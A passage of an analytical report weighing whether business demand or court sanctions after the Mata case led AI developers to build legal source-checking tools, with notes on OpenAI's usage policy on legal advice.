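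By March 2023, before the Mata sanctions, OpenAI's policy already disallowed tailored legal advice that no qualified person had reviewed. A 2024 version included this rule among the requirements for companies building on OpenAI's models, so the single list of October 2025 may have extended it to ordinary users. That would partly support Nippon Life, which treats the 2025 text as the first prohibition.

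The order of events fits business demand better than court cases as the reason companies built tools for checking sources. Harvey's model, Anthropic's citation feature and Anthropic's legal add-on were all products for business customers. OpenAI counted a million business users before the database listed 149 court cases, and the number of users grew fivefold in the following year. The steep rise in listed cases came mostly after the main source-checking tools were on the market.

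The effects of customer demand and court sanctions are difficult to separate after 2023, because law firms are business customers and may have wanted better tools in response to judges fining lawyers. Timing can't show how many firms asked for citations for that reason, or what developers would have built without the sanctions. It can also mislead in individual cases. Thomson Reuters announced its $650 million purchase of Casetext four days after the Mata order, but deals that large take much longer to negotiate. Search and citation also became easier to build as models got better at using outside tools, so some of these products might have appeared at about the same time regardless of what customers or courts wanted.
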